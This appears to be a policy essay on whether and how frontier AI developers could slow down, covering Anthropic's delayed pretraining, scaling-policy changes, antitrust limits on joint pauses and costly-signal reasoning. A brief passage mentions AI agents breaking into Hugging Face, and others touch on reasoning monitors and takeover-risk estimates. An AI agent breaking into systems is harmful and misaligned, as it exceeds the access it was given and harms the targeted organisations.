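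Employees also have reasons to support a slowdown and reasons to oppose one. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and resigned in September. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. A delay might keep people like him. But Rodriguez argues that a company that holds back loses researchers to rivals with better models. Many of the staff who stay presumably own shares, so they may have a financial reason to oppose a delay.

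The Greek news site Reporter.gr, drawing on Reuters, reported in September that some staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that leading laboratories should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown, but deep distrust between Altman and Amodei stood in the way. Staff who want both companies to slow down may not support a delay by their own company alone.

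Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this structure could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the directors' duties might conflict with financial performance.

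The corporate form makes it easier for directors to defend a costly delay, but it does not require them to delay or specify how much money to give up. Directors who believed that staying at the frontier served humanity could cite the same purpose as a reason to start training on time. At Anthropic, the founders' votes probably matter more than the corporate form, because those votes determine whose interpretation of that purpose prevails.

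## Can developers slow down together without a law?

A company that fears losing its lead can promise to slow down if its rivals do too. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading developers' promises to pause moved toward this kind of condition, and most of the 2026 proposals for slowing AI need several companies to act at the same time. An agreement between companies to slow down together may be illegal under American competition law.

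### How the promises acquired conditions

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety standards. Anthropic might loosen these restrictions in response to others' actions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was close, and only after consulting governments.

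A footnote in Anthropic's revised policy of October 2024 extended the exception to ordinary competitors. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in 2025.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop when its safeguards fell short. It would now delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a "significant lead" over competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping unilaterally would help nobody if rivals carried on. Anthropic argued that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also thought that one company could not manage some safeguards for the most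 capable models, such as protecting model weights from a determined state, without government help.

Critics answered that the old clause could matter only when stopping was expensive, and that Anthropic removed it as that moment approached. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, but outsiders would find the new condition very hard to check, since even the companies don't know their leads to within a few weeks. The condition also does not bind Anthropic in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Nine months later, Anthropic postponed pretraining even though it had dropped the promise. But if it had started on time, outsiders could not have accused it of breaking a published rule.

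In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Unlike Anthropic's current policy, which might make the leader wait, this clause would make a company that is behind drop out of the race.

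OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause. The time condition may be close to met, at least by its rival's forecast. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if current trends lasted another year or two. But OpenAI would also have to conclude that Anthropic was ahead and deserved its help, and OpenAI alone makes both judgments.

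### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme that depends less on one company's opinion of another. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops certain work and notifies the other developers, who stop related work. They then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

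The scheme gives developers a stronger incentive to test honestly. A developer that pauses alone loses time to rivals that searched less carefully for dangers. If those rivals have to pause too, the developer loses much less time to them by finding a problem.

The difficulty is deciding which work is "related". After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the scheme might have required Google to suspend only its hacking tests, or all training in which agents use tools. A narrow rule would let competitors continue much the same work under another name. If the rule were broad, one company's carelessly built test environment could halt work across the industry, so its rivals would have a strong incentive to dispute the finding. Amodei's advice that every company should act as if the break-in had happened to it amounts to a voluntary version of the broad rule.

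Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the first and loosest, pausing is voluntary and public pressure is the only sanction. In the second, developers sign an agreement with one another to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any client's model fails its tests. In the fourth and strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The second and third are the most interesting for companies that can't wait for legislation, but they are also the most likely to break competition law, a problem Alaga and Schuett raise.

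### What rivals may agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those that fix prices or limit output, as automatically illegal. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output. Rivals that agree to fund safety research together but set their own timetables are in a much stronger legal position than rivals that agree to develop more slowly.

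A good motive may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. The firm cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about engineers who had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds.

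Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Their proposed class action, filed on 18 September 2026, alleges an illegal deal that would leave customers with less for their money. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the start of the coordination to a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That statement may be the employees' letter of that month, which would be poor evidence of what their employers had agreed.

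The public posts look like approval of an idea, since they contain no common limit or starting date. But the suit shows that a friendly government would not be enough to protect developers, because private plaintiffs can also sue, and the Sherman Act entitles them to three times their losses if they win.

The protection that a government can offer depends on what it does:

- If officials merely sit in on the talks, the companies gain little. Oil companies tried that defence in a 1940 case over propping up petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity.
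- Enforcement agencies can say in advance that they don't intend to challenge a plan, but this does not bind private plaintiffs.
- Congress can grant an exemption. An existing law on joint research gives partial cover, since it guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it was not written for agreements to do less research.
- Congress can order every developer to slow down. The companies would then be obeying a law, with no need to agree among themselves, and they may lawfully lobby for it together.

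Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" from antitrust law. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for weeks and needed no waiver to do so. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* cites experts who agree that no waiver is needed, several of whom pointed to an official statement that competitors may share cybersecurity information. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request a ruse.

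Lehane and Amodei can both be right. Developers probably don't need a new law to tell a rival about a security flaw or settle on a common way to test models, but they probably do need one to agree on when to train the next model. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relays a report that the three companies were also working on an industry standards body, which could do much of the work on security flaws and testing without addressing when to train models.

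### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July, made the most modest proposal. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to stop yet.

In September Amodei set out three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In the second step, according to Holland & Knight's summary, companies might limit their compute, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce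 the danger.

Musk's support was narrower than the headlines suggested. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would do nothing about AI speeding up its own development, which had alarmed Amodei.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Altman backed him. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* places, then

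log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

On OpenAI's main test text, where a perfect predictor would score 0, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If these scores are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 between 2.5. A model that scored about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens on the same assumption, began answering long-standing questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but says OpenAI does not know what they will be.

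That uncertainty is the best argument for Pachocki's limits. Under coordinated pausing, developers stop only after someone discovers a dangerous ability. Developers can often forecast a training run's prediction score from smaller runs, so a limit on the score could stop them before the ability exists. Pachocki's example of a milestone they would have to reach before going further is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

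The score is a shaky basis for an agreement between companies, though. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. One reason is that laboratories split text into tokens differently. If a rival's tokens were 25% longer, a model that predicted the same text equally well would score 0.76 × 1.25 = 0.95 and look closer to GPT-3.5 than to the model it actually matched. Developers could fix this by scoring every model on the same secret text and dividing by the text's length in characters. The score would still miss whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning, which is presumably why Pachocki mentions "other measurements". He did not name a first limit or a date.

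Eight days later, in his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. They went further than his June proposal, which had called for mandatory testing of large models in four areas of risk and a government power to block their deployment. The new principles included a power to block training as well as deployment, and "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement in the form of the 60-to-90-day wait. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference between that wait and Anthropic's own 14 days to pressure from investors, which is plausible. A company would also lose more from a long wait if its rivals did not have to observe it.

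In *How to pace the US frontier*, a response to the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project proposes a much longer wait. One option is to bar companies from using any model in AI research until nine months after its training ended. If a developer trained a frontier model every ten weeks, a 60-day wait would let its researchers use the newest one for only the last ten days before its successor arrived. Under a 90-day wait, they could never use the newest one, and under the nine-month rule they would be about four models behind. The group points out that such a rule would hold companies back little if AI doesn't speed up research much, so people who doubt recursive self-improvement have less reason to oppose it.

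The simplest of its other options is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. A looser version reserves 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving models. Companies would have to publish nearly everything from the safety share, so a company that used that share to improve its models would also help its competitors. A developer could still cheat by selling compute to a friendly customer that produced training data and sold it back, so the group would forbid such purchases.

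The most ambitious option is a legal ceiling on risk, set by outside assessors. The group's example is an average of 1% existential risk a month for each of three companies, meant to bring the total chance of an AI takeover down from 75% to about 40%. The arithmetic works for a period of about 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40.

If the slowdown stretched the dangerous period to three years, the same ceiling would allow about 66%, and keeping to 40% would require a ceiling of just under 0.5%. A monthly limit therefore has to be stricter the more it slows development. The group also concedes that a government could abuse such assessments to punish a company it disliked. Fixed compute shares would affect every company equally, which matters because the administration has been fighting one of them in court.

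| Proposal | What it would limit | When developers could go further | Possible without a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Partly; it asks for government support |
| Amodei's second step, September | Compute, training runs or AI-led research | When common safety standards are met | Standards probably; limits doubtful |
| Pachocki, November | Prediction score and other measures | After a milestone in monitoring | Each company alone, yes; by agreement, doubtful |
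| Amodei's wait, November | Use of new models to build successors | After 60 to 90 days | Each company alone, yes |
| AI Futures Project | Compute shares, age of models used or total risk | When capability tests or risk assessments allow | Designed as regulation |

### The people who said no

Mark Zuckerberg's view is that each company can hold back its own products without waiting for the others, which avoids the legal problem. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit also prefer individual accountability to collective restraint. This approach works for dangers that a company's own customers would notice, but it is much less convincing for a training race, in which a company that holds back may be overtaken. Meta was also trying to catch up, so it had more to lose than Anthropic from any agreement that kept companies in their current positions.

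President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, argued more carefully. Speaking for himself, he said that companies seeking regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reports that the administration was describing the request as moat-digging by 7 October. Koenig calls the exemption "broad", while Amodei had called it narrow. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* found similar doubts in Congress.

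The administration did accept some cooperation. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Altman has suggested that talks about perplexity could serve the Accord's goal of common standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The Accord could give companies an approved place to discuss measurements, but under the reasoning of the 1940 case it would not by itself protect an agreement on limits.

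Smaller companies and their defenders suspect that the leading developers want to keep them out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could meet the requirements. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that an audit is a fixed cost. A $10 million audit would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for a single quarter, but 10 per cent of the annual revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

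Amodei's June proposal partly answers this, since it would cover only models above a compute threshold that most start-ups would never reach. It would still be a barrier for the few companies large enough to challenge the leaders, and those companies matter most for competition. Townhall would rather make developers pay for the harm their products cause, so that their costs grow with the harm rather than with paperwork. That could work for ordinary damage, but it is a weak deterrent to a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

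Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it. He asks why the industry should police itself. A government regulator would address his objection better than a waiver would, and Amodei moved some way towards a regulator in November.

Chinese developers present a different problem, because American law can't bind them. China's state media treated the September plan as an attempt to hold the country back. China Daily called it a club whose rules were written before the guest list, and Alberto Romero quotes the Global Times accusing Washington of seeking a monopoly. The newspapers had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to keep restricting China's supply of chips while asking the country to cooperate.

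China matters so much because Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and he estimates that the American lead is rarely that long. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and halve their speed. If Chinese developers continue at the Americans' old speed, they catch up after 18 months, and the slowdown gains only nine months. If Chinese developers slow to three-quarters of that speed, they catch up after 36 months, and the slowdown gains 18 months.

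The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese companies somewhat too, because they would have less to copy or steal. The case for an American slowdown without China depends on how large this effect would be.

### Calling in a conditional promise

Anthropic's June offer to slow down depends on every other frontier developer verifiably doing the same, a very hard condition to meet. If each of five rivals had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, the last company to decide would be the hardest to persuade, since it would gain the most from racing ahead while the others slowed down.

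If five willing companies each promise to slow down once the others have, they can all keep their word without any of them slowing down. Someone has to set a date, and someone has to check that the others have stopped. It would be easier to hold companies to a promise that named them, took effect when two or three of the leaders had joined, and lapsed if one of those leaders left. Companies too far behind to overtake the leaders within the agreed period would not need to sign.

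Competition law makes it hard for developers to agree to slow down together. If rivals set a shared date for slowing down, their agreement may violate the Sherman Act, and a statement vague enough to publish safely doesn't commit anyone. Companies have more freedom when they act separately, at least on measures that don't put them far behind their rivals. Altman, for example, matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators and said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting that kind of work.

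An American law requiring what Anthropic had offered would replace the company's promise in the United States. The law might still not meet Anthropic's condition as written, because "every other frontier developer" could include a Chinese company that the law doesn't cover. Anthropic could reduce that doubt now by naming the companies it means.

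## How much can outsiders infer from what a company says and gives up?

Any company can say that it delayed a model for safety, even one that was waiting for chips, so the statement is weak evidence of the reason. A costly signal is better evidence. It is an action that requires giving up more than a company without the claimed motive would accept.

When a company says it paused for safety, the size of its loss matters less than whether a company making the same claim falsely would lose more. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* borrows from evolutionary theory the rule that a signal stays reliable only if it costs fakers more than it costs the honest. Suppose a six-week delay costs a company $500 million. A company whose chips are six weeks late loses the same amount whatever it says, so it can claim a safety motive at no extra cost.

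*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats some signals as easier to fake than others. A statement of ethical principles is easy to fake and may be useless for predicting what the company will do. The best signals are very hard to send falsely. For example, OpenAI could not have reported an unknown flaw in a widely used compression tool during its September halt unless someone had found one. The report is good evidence that the security work took place, but not that it was the reason for the halt.

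### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper for the Georgetown research centre CSET, sorts costly signals into four kinds, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether it can recover any of it. The scheme matches that of *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper on problems such as how states avoid war when neither can take the other at its word. The table applies the four kinds to pauses in AI development.

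| Kind | When the company pays | Example | How the signal can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | A published threshold for stopping training | The company drops the promise and loses little |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Building highly restricted computing clusters | It needed the clusters anyway to protect trade secrets |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Monitoring that uses extra computing on every run | It stops paying when nobody is looking |
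| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some back | Research that makes models easier to understand | It would have invested for the return alone |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender will lose something if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs less well, because a company that has already spent the money doesn't lose it again by changing its mind.

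A promise that ties a company's hands is only as credible as the penalty for breaking it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and it dropped the promise in February 2026. Critics complained, but investors valued the company at $380 billion that month and at about $965 billion in May, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Fast-growing revenue probably explains most of that increase. Still, the penalty was too small to make Anthropic keep its promise, so the promise was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

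### The first Claude and a quarrel at OpenAI

*Decoding Intentions* used Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude in 2022 as an example of a costly signal. The paper argued that by waiting until another company had a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur" (quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*). The three researchers classed the revenue Anthropic might lose as an instalment cost. They thought the company had accepted the loss to encourage better industry norms, not to win a larger market share later.

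This reading is too generous, since Anthropic did not know in 2022 how much it was giving up. Anthropic also described the decision publicly only shortly before launching Claude, so outsiders could infer nothing from it for most of the delay. They can still use it as evidence about Anthropic, but it could hardly have shown rivals in 2022 that Anthropic was willing to wait.

One of the researchers, Helen Toner, was on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Sam Altman complained that the paper criticised OpenAI's safety work and praised Anthropic's. In an email seen by the *New York Times*, he told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how the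 public can judge the intentions of companies and countries.

In October 2023 Altman tried to have Toner removed from the board. *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg report in The Star, cites people who said he misrepresented some directors' views to others by telling them that director Tasha McCauley wanted Toner to go. An OpenAI spokesperson said this differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

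The board fired Altman on 17 November. He was back within five days, and Toner left the board. The paper was only part of the reason for the firing, since Toner later said that directors had already been discussing whether to fire Altman, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024).

Altman's complaint relied on the same reasoning as the paper. Outsiders take criticism from a director seriously because a director usually has reasons to keep quiet. By that logic, Toner's praise of a competitor was probably sincere, although her seat on OpenAI's board gave her no special knowledge of Anthropic's motives. Even so, in 2024 she and McCauley wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives."

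### Combining the evidence

Outsiders usually have several pieces of evidence about a delay, some for a safety motive and some against, which they can combine using Bayes' rule. For each piece, they estimate how likely it would be if the company had delayed for safety and divide that by how likely it would be if the company had delayed for another reason. The result is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds of a safety motive by each ratio gives the new odds.

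Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a delay passes the counterfactual test, meaning the developer would have gone ahead on time without the safety concern. The observer then learns that the developer attributed the delay to safety, moved many employees to safety work, and received new chips just as the delay ended. The likelihoods below are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | If safety decided the date | If something else did | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a safety motive so far |
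|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
| Safety announcement | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Large staff transfers | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 78% |
| New chips arrive as the delay ends | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 64% |

The whole calculation is

1 × (0.95 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.6) ≈ 1.78,

and odds of 1.78 to 1 are a probability of 1.78 / 2.78, or about 64%.

The announcement hardly changes the result, because most companies with another motive would have said the same thing. The transfers matter more, because an insincere company would seldom make them. But the starting odds matter at least as much as the evidence. Two people can agree on every fact and every likelihood and still disagree about the company, since a sceptic who begins at 25% ends at about 37%, while someone who trusts the company and begins at 75% ends at about 84%.

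Multiplying the odds this way works only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the motive is known. Five newspaper reports of the same announcement are one piece of evidence. An observer who counted each report separately would multiply the odds by 1.19 five times and reach a probability of 70% from the announcement alone.

Other kinds of dependence are harder to notice. If a company's chips are late, its pretraining staff have less to do, so it can lend them to the security team with little disruption to its other work. Suppose a company without a safety motive has a 20% chance of making large transfers in general, but a 40% chance when its chips are late. Since the observer already knows about the chips, the ratio for the transfers should be 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 instead of 3, assuming the 0.6 chance for a company with a safety motive stays the same. The combined odds then fall to about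 0.89 to 1, or 47%, so allowing for this one plausible connection changes a safety motive from probable to slightly improbable.

### Anthropic's November delay

Nobody has reliable likelihoods for Anthropic's decision to move pretraining from November to January, but outsiders can still judge whether a safety motive makes each fact more likely, and roughly by how much.

Anthropic had disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, very probably the same one, in its October prospectus. The commentator at Tech Trenches, who is otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Companies also tend to avoid reporting bad news about AI when they can. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined more than 7,800 filings about AI and found about two-thirds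 of them overwhelmingly positive. But those were 8-Ks, which report current events. In a prospectus, companies list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a mention of a delay is less surprising there.

The legal risk is good evidence that a delay happened but weaker evidence of its cause, because a company that gave one true reason and left out another would be harder to catch than one that invented a delay. But Anthropic had little need to conceal a shortage of chips, since it told investors in the same prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). thezvi thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus, which makes it a little harder to dismiss the safety delay as a sales pitch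 to investors.

The staff transfers are probably the best public evidence of a safety motive. According to Nolan, the first group of engineers moved indefinitely, so their old teams will still be without them after the delay ends. If Anthropic had only needed to keep them busy for six weeks, it could have lent them out temporarily. Outsiders know the numbers only from Amodei, but hundreds of colleagues would know if they were false.

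### Did Anthropic have the money?

Some published figures make Anthropic look desperate for cash. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives a net loss of $42 billion for 2025 and planned infrastructure spending of $518 billion "in coming year". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026) repeats both figures.

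The spending figure is almost certainly wrong as stated, because Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and could not have spent 70 times as much a year later. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the $518 billion covered a decade. Estimates of the total differ because they count different things. MarketWatch's $807 billion includes potential spending under contracts with different terms, while EconoTimes gave $900.9 billion in committed spending when the shares began trading. Anthropic had redacted its total in the October filing.

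The losses are also misleading because they include more than the cost of running the business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 came from a change in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and it made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter.

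Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. By the time of the October filing, thezvi counted $131 billion, and the share sale then raised another $81 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Even with no revenue, $131 billion would cover about 15 months of those costs. The commitments could become a serious burden if growth stops, but they don't explain why the company would have been unable to pay for a run in November.

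A company's cash is less useful as evidence of whether it can get enough chips. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic needed, partly because they increasingly saw it as a competitor.

### Chips due in December

One of Anthropic's largest new supplies of compute was due shortly before the postponed run. In May 2026 the company agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees while the first capacity arrived. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The two companies then expanded the deal, and by October the prospectus listed a total of up to $120.5 billion, with monthly payments of about $3.1 billion once all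 the capacity was in place. Anthropic expected that to happen in December.

The SpaceX contracts would give Anthropic a lot of capacity. They alone would cost about twice as much as the roughly $1.5 billion a month that Anthropic spent on average on all its compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for all kinds of work, so it could move customers to the new SpaceX chips and free other chips for a training run.

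Anthropic may instead have waited until it had more chips. This hypothesis is untested, and the contract dates alone are not evidence that anyone gave a false reason. Anthropic does not seem to have said which chips the run will use or how many it needs.

Late chips would explain the delay only if Anthropic's plan depended on an earlier delivery that then slipped, and the reports of the contracts mention no such slip. If Anthropic always expected the full capacity in December, it had presumably planned a November run that could start without it. Alternatively, Anthropic could have decided after expanding the deal that a larger run in January was worth waiting for. In that case the chips would have been a reason to wait, but their absence would not have prevented an earlier start.

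A company with a sincere safety concern might also time its delay to end when new chips arrive, because it gives up less by waiting while compute is scarce. That timing is therefore only weak evidence that a chip shortage caused the delay. Outsiders do not have the delivery and scheduling records that could show whether it did.

Amodei's wording leaves room for a reason besides safety. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining "primarily in order to give us time" for security and alignment work, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. "Primarily" may imply a secondary reason or may only reflect careful writing, so it is weak evidence that there was one.

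### Products and publicity

Sceptics point out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. This seriously weakens Anthropic's case, and the October disclosure helps only a little because it does not reveal the date either.

The same sceptics note that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. That is a fair criticism of anyone who described the delay as a general slowdown, but it barely helps explain why pretraining was late. The models released that autumn had gone through pretraining long before, so they would have come out on time whether Anthropic was waiting for security work or for chips.

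Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 have repeatedly come close to a product launch or a financing event, though it concedes that this doesn't prove anyone timed them. But Anthropic had so many launches and financing events that almost any date would have been close to one. Between 1 September and 30 November, it released models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus on 26 October, and listed its shares on 19 November. Amodei's second essay came 11 days after the listing. Of those 91 days, 80 were within 11 days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would have had an 88% chance of being at least as close to one as Amodei's was.

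The November essay came too late to help sell the shares, as Anthropic had already raised its $81 billion. If Anthropic had wanted to use the delay to impress new investors, it would have done better to publicise it in October, when it mentioned the delay among the risks. It could still have wanted to support the share price. Scripps News reported that the company's market value had reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and had since fallen to around $1.3 trillion.

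The public evidence makes a safety motive somewhat more likely than not. The transfers and the October disclosure support this explanation, and a shortage of money is an unlikely alternative. The chips are the main reason for doubt, and someone who already distrusts Anthropic has no strong reason to change their mind.

### Did the September appeals have a financial motive?

Some people also suspected a financial motive behind the September calls for the whole industry to slow down. AI companies spend heavily on each new model because their rivals do. If they all spent less, they would all save money and none would fall behind. A company worried about its costs could therefore want a joint slowdown even if it did not fear AI.

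Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's accounts that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Saving a quarter of that $5.93 billion would have cut Anthropic's costs by about $1.5 billion, enough to turn its operating loss for the half-year into a profit.

That money would be harder to save than the arithmetic suggests. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of the $518 billion in its September draft whether or not it used the capacity, so switching chips off would not save much. Anthropic could instead sell the computing time to customers, who wanted more than it could supply. A joint slowdown would then help its finances mainly by increasing sales.

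*AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026), an article in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, argues that a coordinated slowdown could ease the financial pressure on AI companies, which have to pay for repeated rounds of research while also securing enough infrastructure to serve fast-growing demand. But Hsiao also notes that public evidence does not establish that cost pressure motivated the September appeals.

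That conclusion seems right. The incentive is real, but it also existed in 2025, when Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion and far less cash, and Amodei published no such appeal then. Anthropic also kept expanding its SpaceX contracts during 2026, which would be odd if it hoped to spend less. Neither fact rules out a financial motive, since its commitments had grown along with its cash. OpenAI had not published a prospectus, so outsiders could check even less about Altman's reasons for agreeing.

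### What share prices can show

Chip makers' shares fell after the September appeals. Investors may have taken the appeals seriously and expected AI companies to buy fewer chips, but they had also been worrying for weeks about high valuations and heavy spending on AI. Even if the appeals caused the entire fall, outsiders couldn't infer the motive behind them from it, because chip makers would lose the same sales whether AI companies slowed down out of fear or to save money.

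Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose 15.9% on 30 November. Financial economists would examine such a rise with an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return).

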